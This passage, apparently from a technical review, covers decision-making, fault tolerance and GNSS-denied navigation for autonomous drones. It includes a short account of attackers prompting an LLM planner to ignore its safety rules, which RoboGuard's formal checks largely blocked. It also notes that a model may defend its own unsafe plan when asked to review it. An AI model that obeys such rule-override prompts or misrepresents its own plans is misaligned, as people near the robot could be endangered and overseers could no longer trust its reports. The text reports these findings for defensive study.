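The methods above are easiest to use when the current situation is known. Often the software has only indirect evidence of it and must decide whether to act now or gather more evidence.

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of choices with uncertain results. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a reward for reaching it. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the software cannot directly observe which situation it is in. It assigns a probability to each possible situation and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, with every observation.

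Suppose that before the flight there is a 10 percent chance that a flood has destroyed the bridge. The image software reports "no bridge" 80 percent of the time when the bridge is gone and 10 percent of the time when it is standing. After one such report, the probability that it is gone is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

A second pass with the same result raises it to 0.88, provided the errors are independent. If the same patch of cloud caused an error both times, the second report adds much less. A POMDP includes the information gained in the value of an action, so it can show whether another pass is worth the fuel.

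An onboard computer can rarely solve such a planning problem exactly. With five possible actions and four possible observations after each, every step multiplies the number of possible futures by 20. Looking ten steps ahead means examining about 10 trillion futures, which would take about four months at a million per second. Looking four steps ahead means examining only 160,000, which would take less than a fifth of a second.

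Onboard software therefore approximates. It may plan only a few steps ahead, sample some possible futures at random, or assume that the most likely situation is the real one. The last shortcut is fast, but after one report at the bridge, software using it would treat a 53 percent chance that the bridge is standing as a certainty, so it would not plan a second pass.

### Continue, detour or return

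Whatever method produces the options, the software needs a way to compare them. Suppose the aircraft has found unexpected danger on its route and can continue, make a detour or return home. A simple score is

success probability × mission value − loss probability × aircraft value

If people have set the aircraft's value at 20, the scores for three different mission values are:

| Option | Chance of success | Chance of losing the aircraft | Score, mission value 2 | Score, mission value 10 | Score, mission value 30 |
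|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.8 | 0.3 | −4.4 | 2 | **18** |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | **3** | 13 |
| Return | 0 | 0.02 | **−0.4** | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The chances for "continue" add up to more than 1 because the aircraft may send its pictures and then be lost.

The danger and the aircraft are the same in every column, but the best choice changes from return to detour to continue as the mission value rises. Returning is best below a mission value of 3.2, and continuing is best above about 13.3. Doubling both the mission value and the aircraft value would not change the choice, which depends on their ratio. The software calculates the best choice in flight, but people settle much of the decision when they set these values before take-off.

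The choice also depends on the probabilities, which the software has to estimate from limited evidence. With a mission value of 10, the aircraft should take the detour if continuing carries a 30 percent risk of loss, but it should continue if the risk is below 25 percent. The software is unlikely to estimate the risk that precisely. When two options score almost the same, designers may prefer one that keeps other choices open, such as a detour that passes near a landing site.

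Values can also go out of date. The pictures may be worth 30 to a commander planning to cross the river at noon and almost nothing an hour later. People can give the software a schedule that lowers the value after noon, but if the commander moves the crossing to 3 p.m. while the command link is down, the aircraft will still use the old schedule.

### What deliberation on board would require

In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, a paper presented at the EuroGNC conference on flight guidance and control, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) examine this trade-off between completing the mission and preserving the aircraft. They call weighing such goals on board "goal-level deliberation" and derive its requirements from three civil cargo missions.

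In the simplest mission, the aircraft delivers parts to an offshore wind farm. It needs permission to enter, follows a listed route inside, and circles if the turbine is not ready. In an emergency it flies home or, as a last resort, crashes into the sea on purpose. There are few places to land on the way, so the software has few options to compare.

In the second mission, an aircraft flies between two regional airports and can divert to a third. An accident on a motorway may bring rescue helicopters into its path, or the weather may exceed its limits. The aircraft has to decide whether to continue, divert or go back, but it gets most of the information it needs from services on the ground.

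The hardest mission is delivering aid after a disaster. The aircraft may have several destinations, some of which it has to find itself, and people may be standing in a drop zone when it arrives. It cannot deliberately crash, because no safe crash site is known and later deliveries may depend on the aircraft.

Nagarajan and colleagues derive from these cases three kinds of change that the software must handle: changes in the surroundings, in the aircraft's own condition, and in whether a goal is still achievable. For each kind, they want both a tactical and a strategic response. A tactical response, such as flying around a storm, deals with the immediate problem. A strategic response is a decision about whether to continue, drop or add a goal, or change the order of goals. The two are often linked, since a long detour around the storm may leave too little fuel for the last delivery.

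A review of existing methods found plenty of work on routes, flight paths and emergency landings, but little on whether a single aircraft should still attempt a task. Most planners treat every task as essential unless an emergency prevents it, and research on choosing tasks is mainly about dividing them among several aircraft. In one well-developed mission system, the pilot still decides any changes to objectives. In another study, the onboard software uses several criteria at once, but only to find a path to a single destination.

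Nagarajan and colleagues propose separate functions to generate plans, evaluate them and carry them out. If two plans achieve every goal but only one passes within reach of a landing site, the evaluation function should rank that one higher. They leave open how much a landing site is worth compared with a delivery, the same value judgment that decided the three-option example.

The paper argues for what to build but presents no algorithm, experiment or flight test. Its authors acknowledge that their survey is selective, so other work may already fill some of the gaps they describe. Their view of the command link needs care in a military setting. They write that losing it "should not be a critical issue for highly autonomous operations", but they want a persistent link to ground services for weather and airspace information unless onboard sensors can provide the same information. Interference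 that blocks orders may well block those updates too.

### Twenty-four people repair an incomplete plan

Software can compare only the options its model can represent. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (2021), Singh and Miller of the University of Melbourne and Reid of Australia's defence department tested whether people could make up for a gap in the model without rewriting it.

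The 24 participants, whose backgrounds included defence science and government, acted as operators of several simulated surveillance aircraft. The aircraft had to photograph vessels, visit friendly sites and sometimes deliver pallets. In each of six tasks, participants saw a plan from an automated planner and then received an intelligence update containing something the planner could not represent. In one task the update reported fog in two squares of the map, but participants could not directly instruct the planner to avoid fog.

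Participants drew up an alternative plan and wrote, in ordinary English, the instructions they would give the planner. The researchers translated these instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time that uses terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". To account for the fog, a participant might say that an aircraft should never photograph the vessel in the two affected squares. The planner can follow that instruction without being given the reason for it.

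The planner then produced a new plan, and the researchers scored it with a separate model that did include the new information. A plan earned 20 points for each goal or preference achieved and 10 for keeping preferred tasks in order, and lost 1 for each action. The table shows average scores, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Intelligence update | Original plan | With participants' constraints | Best possible | Share of the gap closed |
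|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over part of the area | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 81% |
| One vessel friendly, one hostile and armed | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 26% |
| One aircraft slowed by headwinds | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 61% |
| One aircraft out of service, one vessel friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 86% |
| Two aircraft low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 34% |
| Location of a pallet uncertain | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 69% |

The constraints raised scores by 10.2 percent on average, to 8.2 percent below the best possible score. They failed to improve the plan in nine of 144 cases and made it worse in one, where the participant had misunderstood the update.

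The participants did well when the update ruled something out, such as a foggy square or a broken aircraft. They closed much less of the gap when they had to gamble on whether an aircraft would be shot down or run out of fuel. The researchers had not told them how many points each result was worth, so they could not have calculated the best gamble. An operator who does not know how her commander values the aircraft and the mission would face the same difficulty.

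Participants stated a result they wanted or wished to avoid in 112 cases, and dictated particular moves in 32. In the fog task, many participants' own plans sent an aircraft on a longer route than necessary, but the planner found a shorter route when they told it only where not to take the photograph. The more participants relied on such general instructions, however, the more the planner's solutions differed from what they had in mind. An operator who sees an aircraft do something unexpected may stop trusting it, even when its plan is better than hers.

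Planning also became much slower, rising from an average of 0.57 seconds for the original plans to 55 seconds for those with participants' constraints. In the headwind task the average was 318 seconds, long enough for an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second to cover about 16 km. The planner treated the instructions as preferences rather than strict rules, so it could not use them to discard options early, as a constraint planner discards options that would miss a deadline.

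The experiment supports asking people for help while the link still works, or before an expected loss of contact. But the participants had no time limit, and the researchers did the translation by hand, which took about half an hour for the six tasks. It is uncertain whether a busy operator could write a correct constraint herself while several aircraft wait for help.

### Policies trained in simulation

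Some researchers replace hand-written planning rules with a learned policy, usually a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to flight commands. Reinforcement learning trains the network in a simulator, using a numerical reward to strengthen behaviour that works. The trained network can react to an obstacle in a fraction of a second, without searching through possible routes.

The network may learn the training scenes instead of a general skill. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a quadcopter policy reached its goal in 99.5 percent of trials in the environment where it had trained, but it had adapted to that environment's fixed obstacles rather than learning to avoid obstacles in general. More varied training helps only up to a point. The policy trained with the most randomness did no better than one trained with somewhat less.

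Tests in familiar conditions can therefore hide large differences between policies. *AeroBridge-TTA* (2026) compares an ordinary learned policy with one that adjusts during flight when the aircraft responds differently than expected. Both succeeded in about 96 percent of simulated trials within the range of training conditions. Outside that range, the adaptive policy succeeded in 62.7 percent and the ordinary one in about 41 percent. The adaptive policy's advantage was 33 percentage points when the aircraft was 40 percent heavier than normal, but under 2 points in strong wind.

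*ClearNav* (2026) found a similar pattern with obstacles. Its changes to the training method improved performance only when the obstacles, the size of the flying area or the speeds differed from those in training. The policy trained without those changes flew into a net during a real flight.

Policies sometimes work in unfamiliar conditions. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained entirely on a simulated 0.7 kg drone flew outdoors on a real drone weighing more than 7 kg. It avoided obstacles and followed its goal even though the drone's position estimate was poor. This demonstration is encouraging, but there is still no dependable way to predict which changes a policy will tolerate.

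All four studies concern flying, whether avoiding obstacles, reaching a point, or coping with extra weight. A policy of this kind could help an aircraft follow a river valley to the ford, but it would not infer that the commander now needs a picture of the ford.

### Plans written by a language model

Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, might supply some of that missing knowledge. A model can relate "find out whether lorries can cross" to bridges, fords and ferries even if no engineer wrote a method for each. Emami, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Prompts to Protection* that such models can adapt to new tasks from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, whereas reinforcement learning needs further training. Rizzo and colleagues mention ChatHTN, a task-network planner that uses ChatGPT to break down tasks for which the planner has no suitable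 method.

Emami and colleagues favour running the model on computers at the edge of the network, close to the aircraft, because they respond faster than a distant data centre. An aircraft that has lost its links could reach neither, so it would need a model small enough to run on board.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) shows how to keep a language model from controlling an aircraft directly. The model receives the operator's request, the aircraft's state and a list of objects the cameras have found. In a single pass, it writes a plan of permitted commands, such as "take off to 5 metres" and "move forward 3 metres". Ordinary software carries out the commands in order and calls the model again only if one fails, up to a fixed number of times.

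A separate program checks every movement against a height range and a boundary around the take-off point. It blocks any command that would cross the boundary and reports the failure to the planner. If a requested height is outside the range, the program changes it to the nearest permitted height. As with a run-time monitor, engineers can verify this check separately from the language model. But changing a height can leave the aircraft too low, for example if the plan calls for a climb to 150 metres to clear a mast and the limit is 120.

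Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions in a simulator and described the results but gave no success rates. Plans were most reliable when the instruction contained exact numbers or positions. Searches for objects depended on what the cameras recognised, and in plans with several steps, an undetected failure in one step could ruin the rest. Instructions that named objects used only five kinds, among them a car, a bench and a fire hydrant, so the trials provide little evidence about instructions involving a flooded river crossing.

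A more basic weakness in the design is that the software requests a new plan only when a command fails. If a vehicle drives away after the model has written the plan, the aircraft can still fly to the vehicle's old position and take a picture, so nothing triggers a new plan. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that the system is brittle when the scene changes during a mission. It would need to compare expected and observed conditions, which is the first step in goal-driven autonomy.

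Outdoor evidence is also limited. A comparison in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) shows that most earlier projects used simulators or small indoor drones.

### Checking a plan before the aircraft flies it

A language model can write a plausible plan that the aircraft cannot carry out. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4) translated missions into formal rules and judged whether the missions were feasible. A separate program calculated which positions the aircraft could start from and still reach its target in time, and it caught an impossible mission produced by a flawed translation. All three models were released by early 2025, so newer ones may make fewer such errors. The program also had a complete map, which an aircraft over a flooded valley would lack.

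Other checks measure how close a plan comes to breaking a rule. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses signal temporal logic, which gives a plan a positive margin if it satisfies a rule and a negative one if it does not. If the rule is to stay at least 50 metres from a mast, a path that passes at 62 metres has a margin of 12 and one that passes at 45 metres has a margin of −5. If the margin is negative, the system revises the faulty timing or path.

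The overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes one such check, RoboGuard, which turns safety rules into temporal logic and corrects plans that conflict with them. When attackers used prompts designed to make the planning model ignore its rules, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent.

The result is only as good as the rules, which language models often write too. A case study in the same overview found that GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct grammar, but it left open whether they had the right meaning. If an operator says "stay north of the river until the convoy has left" and the model writes a rule that lets the aircraft cross when the convoy starts moving, a plan that crosses too early will pass. *As You Wish* (2026), which plans agricultural missions, reduces this risk by generating the rules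 separately from the plan, but an ambiguous instruction can still make both wrong in the same way.

Another option is to have a language model criticise the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which such critics found at most 90 percent of the faults. A model that writes an unsafe plan may also defend it when asked to review it. Exhaustive formal checking avoids that problem, but it becomes impractical for long plans because the number of cases grows so fast. An onboard planner may therefore have to work in short stages, checking the next few minutes thoroughly and leaving the rest provisional.

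## Flying and navigating after faults or interference

A new plan helps only if the aircraft can still fly it and determine its own position. Damage can take away much of the aircraft's control, and interference can make satellite navigation unusable. Software can compensate for much of either loss if it detects the problem in time.

### Detecting a failed rotor

Fault-detection software compares what a part is doing with what it should be doing. If the flight computer commands a motor to turn at 10,000 revolutions a minute and a sensor measures 1,500, the motor has failed or something has jammed it. A lost propeller is harder to detect because the bare motor still turns at the commanded speed, so the software has to infer the missing thrust from how the aircraft moves.

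Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built one detector for a stopped motor and another for a missing propeller. In simulated figure-of-eight flights, the detectors took about 0.03 seconds to identify a stopped motor and about 0.18 seconds to identify a missing propeller. An earlier method, which the researchers rebuilt because its code was not public, took 0.23 and 0.25 seconds.

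Such small differences matter because the aircraft's tilt grows with the square of time. An uncorrected imbalance that accelerates the tilt at 20 radians per second squared would tilt the aircraft by half a degree in 0.03 seconds but by 36 degrees in 0.25 seconds. The simulated aircraft survived every motor failure and 90 percent of propeller failures with the faster detectors, compared with 70 percent of motor failures and 60 percent of propeller failures with the slower method. When a rotor failed during take-off, the slower method took about 0.19 seconds to respond and the aircraft crashed, whereas the new software responded in 0.02 seconds and the aircraft kept climbing.

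### Sharing the work among surviving controls

Once the software knows what has failed, it can divide the work among the controls that remain. Engineers call this control allocation.

Suppose each of an aeroplane's two ailerons can move 20 degrees either way, and each degree adds one unit of rolling force. Together they provide up to 40 units in either direction. If the left aileron jams at 4 degrees, the right one has to hold 4 degrees the other way to keep the wings level. The aircraft then has only 16 units of rolling force in one direction and 24 in the other. It can fly home, but it has to turn more gently and may be unable to land in a gusty crosswind. On some aircraft, the rudder or tail surfaces can supply part of the missing rolling force.

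A quadcopter has no spare controls. Its four rotors have to control four things: total lift, roll, pitch and yaw, which is rotation about the vertical axis. If the front-left rotor stops, the rear-left rotor alone has to balance both rotors on the right, or the aircraft rolls. The front-right rotor alone has to balance both rotors at the back, or the aircraft pitches. In terms of thrust:

rear left = front right + rear right

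front right = rear left + rear right

Both equations hold only if the rear-right thrust is zero. The controller therefore has to cut that healthy rotor's thrust almost to zero, and the other two rotors each carry half the aircraft's weight instead of a quarter. Thrust rises with the square of rotor speed, so they have to turn about 41 percent faster. Because these two rotors turn in the same direction, the body spins the other way until air resistance balances the twisting force. The controller gives up control of yaw to keep control of height and position.

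Two rotors can do this only if they can lift the whole aircraft. They also need some thrust left over for steering. If the available thrust is n times the weight, the greatest horizontal acceleration in level flight, ignoring air resistance, is

g × √(n² − 1)

If an aircraft's four rotors can lift three times its weight, they allow an acceleration of 2.8 g, and two of them allow 1.1 g. If a heavier load means the four rotors can lift only 2.2 times the weight, two allow less than 0.5 g. Zhou and colleagues' route planner applies this kind of acceleration limit, with allowances for air resistance and safety, as soon as the software detects a failed rotor. Without the limit, the planner could choose a turn that the damaged aircraft cannot make.

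### From the laboratory to a forest

In 2014 Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea of ETH Zurich reported flights by quadcopters that had lost one propeller or two opposite ones. The aircraft spun continuously, and the controller moved them sideways by tilting the axis of the spin. These flights showed that a quadcopter can lose a rotor without crashing. But according to Zhou and colleagues, many later experiments still relied on satellite positioning or cameras around the room to locate the aircraft. Researchers also often triggered the failure by computer, so the controller did not have to detect which rotor had stopped.

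Zhou and colleagues removed both kinds of help. Someone struck a propeller of their hovering 1.15 kg quadcopter with a wooden stick, which jammed the motor. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The aircraft dropped from 1 metre to 45 cm, then climbed back while spinning nearly twice a second (11 radians a second).

The team then flew the aircraft with a failed rotor through an unfamiliar patch of forest, about 30 by 20 metres. The aircraft used its own laser scanner to find gaps, some less than a metre wide, and flew at 0.8 metres a second. Plates on the landing gear increased air resistance, which slowed the aircraft's spin enough for the scanner to work. The aircraft deviated from its planned path by about 9 cm on average.

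The method therefore maintained control after a real failure, but at walking pace and over a short distance. It does not cover the loss of two rotors, and the researchers warn that strong wind could degrade control. It also needs a fairly powerful onboard computer. Further work on rotor failure continues in simulation. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026), for example, a simulated quadcopter stays on its path after one rotor stops at the 20-second mark.

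### Adapting to damage nobody has identified

The forest flight depended on active fault tolerance, in which software identifies a fault and adjusts the controller accordingly. Passive fault tolerance uses a single controller with enough margin to fly both a healthy and a damaged aircraft. It doesn't require diagnosing the fault, but the controller has to be conservative even when nothing is wrong.

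Adaptive control lies between the two. The software continually estimates how strongly the aircraft responds to its controls and adjusts its commands to match. If a control movement that normally pitches the nose at 8 degrees a second produces only 4, the software estimates that the control has lost half its effect and doubles its commands. It can do this without identifying the cause, which might be ice, a bent hinge or a missing piece of tail.

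Software that adapts too slowly may not compensate for damage in time to save the aircraft, but if it adapts too quickly, it may respond to a gust as if it were damage and overcorrect. Adaptation also cannot increase the maximum force a damaged control surface can produce. If a surface must move 15 degrees to do what 7.5 degrees used to do, and can move only 20, it has only 5 degrees left for an emergency.

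An aircraft can therefore fly well while its margin shrinks. The controller works harder to hold the same path, so an operator who watches only the path sees nothing wrong. In a growing number of studies, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands look for signs of this loss in the controller's activity.

### The Delft indicator

In a study from September 2026, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, measured how closely each sample of control activity resembles the one before it. On a quadcopter the samples are rotor speeds. The software first subtracts a short moving average to remove normal, slow corrections. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the remaining values, with an average of about zero, the indicator is roughly

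r = (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

A value near 0 means that one sample is little help in predicting the next, while a value near 1 means that each disturbance fades slowly. In the simplest model, a fraction r of a disturbance remains after each sample, so half of it is gone after 2.3 samples at r = 0.74, 3.7 samples at r = 0.83 and 13.5 samples at r = 0.95. Slower recovery is a common sign that a system is approaching a point where it will no longer recover. Ecologists and climate scientists use the same idea, which they call critical slowing down.

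The researchers first simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart. They multiplied the pull that topples the pole by several factors, left the controller unchanged, and ran 100 simulations for each one.

| Toppling pull (normal = 1) | Average angle error | Median indicator | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17° | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.14° | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.16° | 0.79 | 0% |
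| 2.5 | 0.59° | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 31° | Not calculated | 98% |

The median indicator rose from 0.73 at the easiest setting to 0.79 at twice the normal pull, while the pole's average angle error hardly changed. The indicator reached 0.83 at the last setting before the one at which 98 percent of runs failed. By then the angle error had also more than tripled, so the indicator's advantage over watching the pole was at the earlier stage.

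A second simulation shows why no single value of the indicator can serve as an alarm. The researchers made the cart lighter, so the controller had to react faster than it easily could. The indicator rose from 0.71 with a 2 kg cart to 0.79 with a 0.2 kg cart, and at 0.2 kg the pole fell in one run out of 100. With a 0.1 kg cart, it fell every time. The pole was therefore safe at a reading of 0.79 in the first simulation but occasionally fell at the same reading in the second.

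Getting a reliable reading also takes time. The pendulum software calculated each value from 32 samples, which cover about a third of a second. For a simple series of this kind, chance makes each value vary by about 0.12, more than twice the rise from 0.74 to 0.79. Averaging 100 separate readings would reduce that variation to about 0.01 but would take 32 seconds.

### Flights with damaged propellers

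The researchers next simulated a quadcopter with one weakened rotor. The quadcopter could still hover after that rotor lost 90 percent of its thrust, but it lost control on every figure-of-eight flight once the loss reached 80 percent. The indicator had already risen during the hover. In service, an aircraft could use this to check itself in gentle flight before attempting a demanding manoeuvre.

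Real flights supported the idea only partly. The team cut pieces off the blades of one propeller on a small quadcopter, reducing that rotor's thrust by about 15 percent and then by 21.5 percent. They flew five hovers and five figures of eight with the undamaged propeller and at each level of damage. With the smaller loss, the aircraft followed the figure of eight well, although the indicator was higher than normal. With the larger loss, three of the five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two the aircraft repeatedly shot upwards out of control.

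The hover test clearly revealed the larger loss but not the smaller one. An operator relying on a hover check would therefore have missed damage that had already reduced the margin in faster flight. Five flights per condition are too few to establish how often the check would fail.

*Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15 percent of a blade missing. The indicator rose with damage, but the readings overlapped considerably. A random reading from flights with 10 percent damage exceeded one from undamaged flights 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if damage made no difference. At 15 percent damage, the figure was 76 percent. The indicator also rose more when a rear rotor was damaged, probably because the battery sat towards the back and those rotors were already working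 harder.

In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) moved from monitoring to forecasting loss of control. They used recorded flights of four quadcopters that had lost control, and their method detected sudden uncontrolled climbs on other aircraft without retuning.

The indicator needs a reference reading from the healthy aircraft, and it does not show the cause of a problem or how much margin remains. It also cannot warn of a sudden fault, such as a snapped blade or a motor jammed by a stick, because stability does not decline gradually beforehand. The indicator can help with wear, accumulating damage or a badly tuned controller, but an aircraft still needs fast fault detection for sudden failures.

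### Why inertial navigation drifts

A stable aircraft may still not know where it is. Without satellite signals, it can estimate its position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, a method called inertial navigation. The software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. A constant error in acceleration therefore grows with the square of time:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

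If an accelerometer reads one thousandth of g too high, the position error grows with the square of time, reaching about 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten.

Gyroscope errors grow even faster at first. A gyroscope that drifts by one degree an hour throws off the software's estimate of which way is down, so the software counts a little of gravity as forward acceleration. The resulting position error is about 1.7 metres after one minute and 1.7 kilometres after ten.

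Better instruments slow the drift in an aircraft's position estimate but don't stop it, so the aircraft still needs an occasional outside measurement to correct the estimate. It can get one by comparing its surroundings with a stored map.

### Correction by camera

An aircraft can use a camera to track features on the ground from one picture to the next and calculate how far it has moved. This slows the growth of the error in its estimated position, but small mistakes still add up. Comparing the picture with a map or satellite photograph can remove the accumulated error.

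*NGPS* (2026) describes software that locates an aircraft flying at 60 to 150 metres by matching its camera images to satellite photographs. The software estimates the quality of each match and gives doubtful ones less weight, which reduced the position error by 11 percent compared with weighting all matches equally. It also uses the aircraft's speed to predict which part of the photograph to search, which cut failed matches by 32 percent at 4 metres a second.

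Satellite photographs are much less useful close to the ground, where a drone's camera sees walls and the sides of trees instead of roofs and treetops. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that won a German competition to fly a 9 km course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. The drone tracked its movement with a camera and measured the heights of nearby objects with a laser scanner. It corrected its position estimate by comparing the edges of buildings and trees with a public height map, ignoring height changes of less than 5 metres so that parked cars and bushes would not cause errors. The drone made kilometre-scale flights through built-up areas, forest and open fields, and the researchers report that the correction substantially reduced its drift.

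An open field has few edges to match. The drone also used a compass to align its measurements with the map, and steel-reinforced concrete runways disturbed the compass.

*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes another approach, which matches the shapes of buildings to a map of their outlines. It works only where there are buildings, but it needs no compass heading. It also needs no satellite photographs, so a change of season should affect it less. All methods that use an ordinary camera work poorly in darkness and cloud, and over featureless sea or desert.

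### Correction by terrain

Terrain navigation works in the dark and locates an aircraft by matching ground heights to a map. If a barometer puts the aircraft at 1,200 metres above sea level and a radar altimeter measures 850 metres to the ground, the ground below is at 350 metres. That height matches every point on the map's 350-metre contour lines. As the aircraft flies on and measures ground heights of 370 and then 410 metres, fewer paths across the map fit the whole sequence.

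The software usually estimates the aircraft's position with a particle filter. It starts with thousands of guesses, moves each one according to the inertial sensors, and compares the terrain height at each guess with the measurement. It gives more weight to guesses that fit and replaces those that do not. If it discards all the guesses near the true position too early, it may be unable to find that position again.

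Terrain-referenced navigation fails over flat ground, where every possible position fits the measurements equally well, and it can give the wrong position over forest. Park and Bang (2025) note in *Contours-seeking Proposal Density Particle Filter and Resilient Terrain-referenced Navigation* that the radar signal often reflects from the treetops. On a slope that rises 5 metres in every 100, trees 8 metres tall can shift the estimated position by 160 metres. On a slope ten times as steep, the shift is 16 metres.

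Park and Bang deal with this by allowing for both explanations, bare ground and treetops, and moving guesses towards the contours that fit either. In their numerical tests, the filter remained stable even when the inertial sensors had an unknown, changing error. They assume that the approximate height of the trees is already available to the software, and they did not test the method in flight.

### Correction by magnetic map

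Rocks in the Earth's crust slightly change the magnetic field from place to place, and these variations are stable enough to map. They exist under cloud, at night and over desert, and an enemy can hardly jam them. But they are weak, typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres in a total field of 25,000 to 65,000, according to *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025). The aircraft's own electronics and metal can produce interference 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the variations.

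Muradoğlu and colleagues work for Q-CTRL, an Australian company that makes magnetic navigation equipment. They flew a crewed Cessna more than 6,700 km in February 2025 and compared their system with a high-grade inertial one. The table gives the errors at the end of five flights.

| Source of speed data | Distance flown | Inertial error | Magnetic map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed only | 365 km | 19.3 km | 515 m |
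| Full three-dimensional velocity | 365 km | 319 m | 22 m |
| Full three-dimensional velocity | 420 km | 5.1 km | 112 m |
| Airspeed only | 580 km | 40 km | 2 km |
| Airspeed only | 300 km | 40 km | 2 km |

The company's best figure, 22 metres, comes from a flight in which both systems received full velocity data. Without satellites, an aircraft may have only an airspeed sensor to measure its speed, and that sensor cannot detect wind. An unknown wind of 10 metres a second carries an aircraft 6 km off course in ten minutes. With airspeed alone, the magnetic system ended between 515 metres and 2 km from the true position, which could be accurate enough to return an aircraft to the right valley but not to a runway.

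The company's claim of a 46-fold improvement also needs careful interpretation because it comes from the 420 km flight. On that flight, the inertial system did far worse than on the other flight with full velocity data, and the magnetic system was five times less accurate than at its best.

Small drones face a further difficulty because they can carry only weaker sensors. Lemonwala and Niure Kandel (2026), in *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, studied a type of magnetic sensor whose readings repeat as the field strength changes, so the same reading can mean several different fields. A longer measurement gives a finer reading, but the readings repeat at smaller intervals: about every 700 nanotesla with a measurement of 51 microseconds, and every 49 nanotesla with one of 733 microseconds.

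The researchers' software sets the measurement time according to how certain the aircraft's position is. When the position is very uncertain, the software uses short measurements, which are coarse but not misleading. It lengthens them as comparison with the map narrows down the possible positions. The researchers tested this on US Air Force data from two flights of a crewed survey aircraft, but simulated the sensor. The average errors were 59 and 69 metres with a good sensor, and 217 and 224 metres with a weak one. With the weak sensor, a fixed measurement time gave an average error of about 300 metres.

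When the simulated navigation started with an uncertainty of 1.5 km, the typical error at the end of a ten-minute stretch of one flight was 43 metres, compared with 199 metres for the best fixed method. But in one or two runs out of 30, the software settled on the wrong place and never recovered. The errors in those runs were so large that the average error over all runs was no better than with the older method.

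The route also affects navigation accuracy. In simulated missions, a planner that steered over ground with more magnetic variation made flights about 9 percent longer. Together with the adjustable sensor, it cut errors by 27 to 43 percent compared with a straight route and a fixed sensor. A longer route uses more fuel but can improve the position estimate, though only where a good magnetic map exists. Muradoğlu and colleagues note that public maps have limited detail and cover the oceans poorly, and that severe solar storms can hide the variations.

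### Rejecting a satellite fix that does not fit

Interference can also leave an aircraft with a false satellite position instead of none. The usual protection is a consistency test. Before each satellite fix arrives, the software predicts where the aircraft should be and how uncertain that prediction is. It then calculates

difference between fix and prediction / √(prediction uncertainty² + fix uncertainty²)

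and rejects the fix if the result exceeds a limit, often about 3. If the prediction is uncertain by 10 metres and the fix by 5, the combined uncertainty is about 11 metres and the software rejects a fix more than 34 metres from the prediction.

A limit of 3 also rejects about one good fix in 370. At one fix a second, that is about ten an hour, which does no harm because the next good fix arrives a second later. But if the software underestimates how far its prediction has drifted, it can keep rejecting correct fixes as the prediction gets worse, so designers have to give it a way to start accepting satellite fixes again.

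The test also weakens when the aircraft most depends on it. After ten minutes without satellite navigation, the predicted position may be uncertain by 500 metres, and the software would then accept a fix that is wrong by a kilometre.

Gradual errors are harder to catch than sudden ones, which stand out against the prediction. Each fix that passes the test also updates the estimate from which the software makes its next prediction. A slowly growing error may therefore shift the prediction along with it, keeping the difference between the prediction and the next fix too small to detect.

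The remedy is to compare the satellite position with an estimate that satellite data does not correct. A separate inertial estimate can work for a few minutes, but its drift soon makes a disagreement hard to interpret. A map-based position is a better check over longer periods. If a magnetic map position is normally accurate to 70 metres but is 500 metres from the satellite position, at least one of them is wrong. The software still has to determine which, and this is easier with a third source such as a camera.

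### When faults arrive together

Most of this evidence concerns one problem at a time, but one fault can cause another. The spin that follows a rotor failure blurs camera pictures, distorts laser scans and disturbs the inertial sensors. An accelerometer 5 cm from the axis of a spin of 11 radians per second measures about 6 metres per second squared from the spin alone, more than half of gravity. The software has to separate this acceleration from the aircraft's real movement. Zhou and colleagues' forest flight relied on the plates, the laser scanner and the new controller, and might have failed if any one of them had been missing.

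Interference can block the command link and satellite navigation at once, so the aircraft loses its operator's help just as its position estimate begins to drift. A damaged motor may change the aircraft's magnetic field, which would disturb magnetic navigation until the software learned the new pattern.

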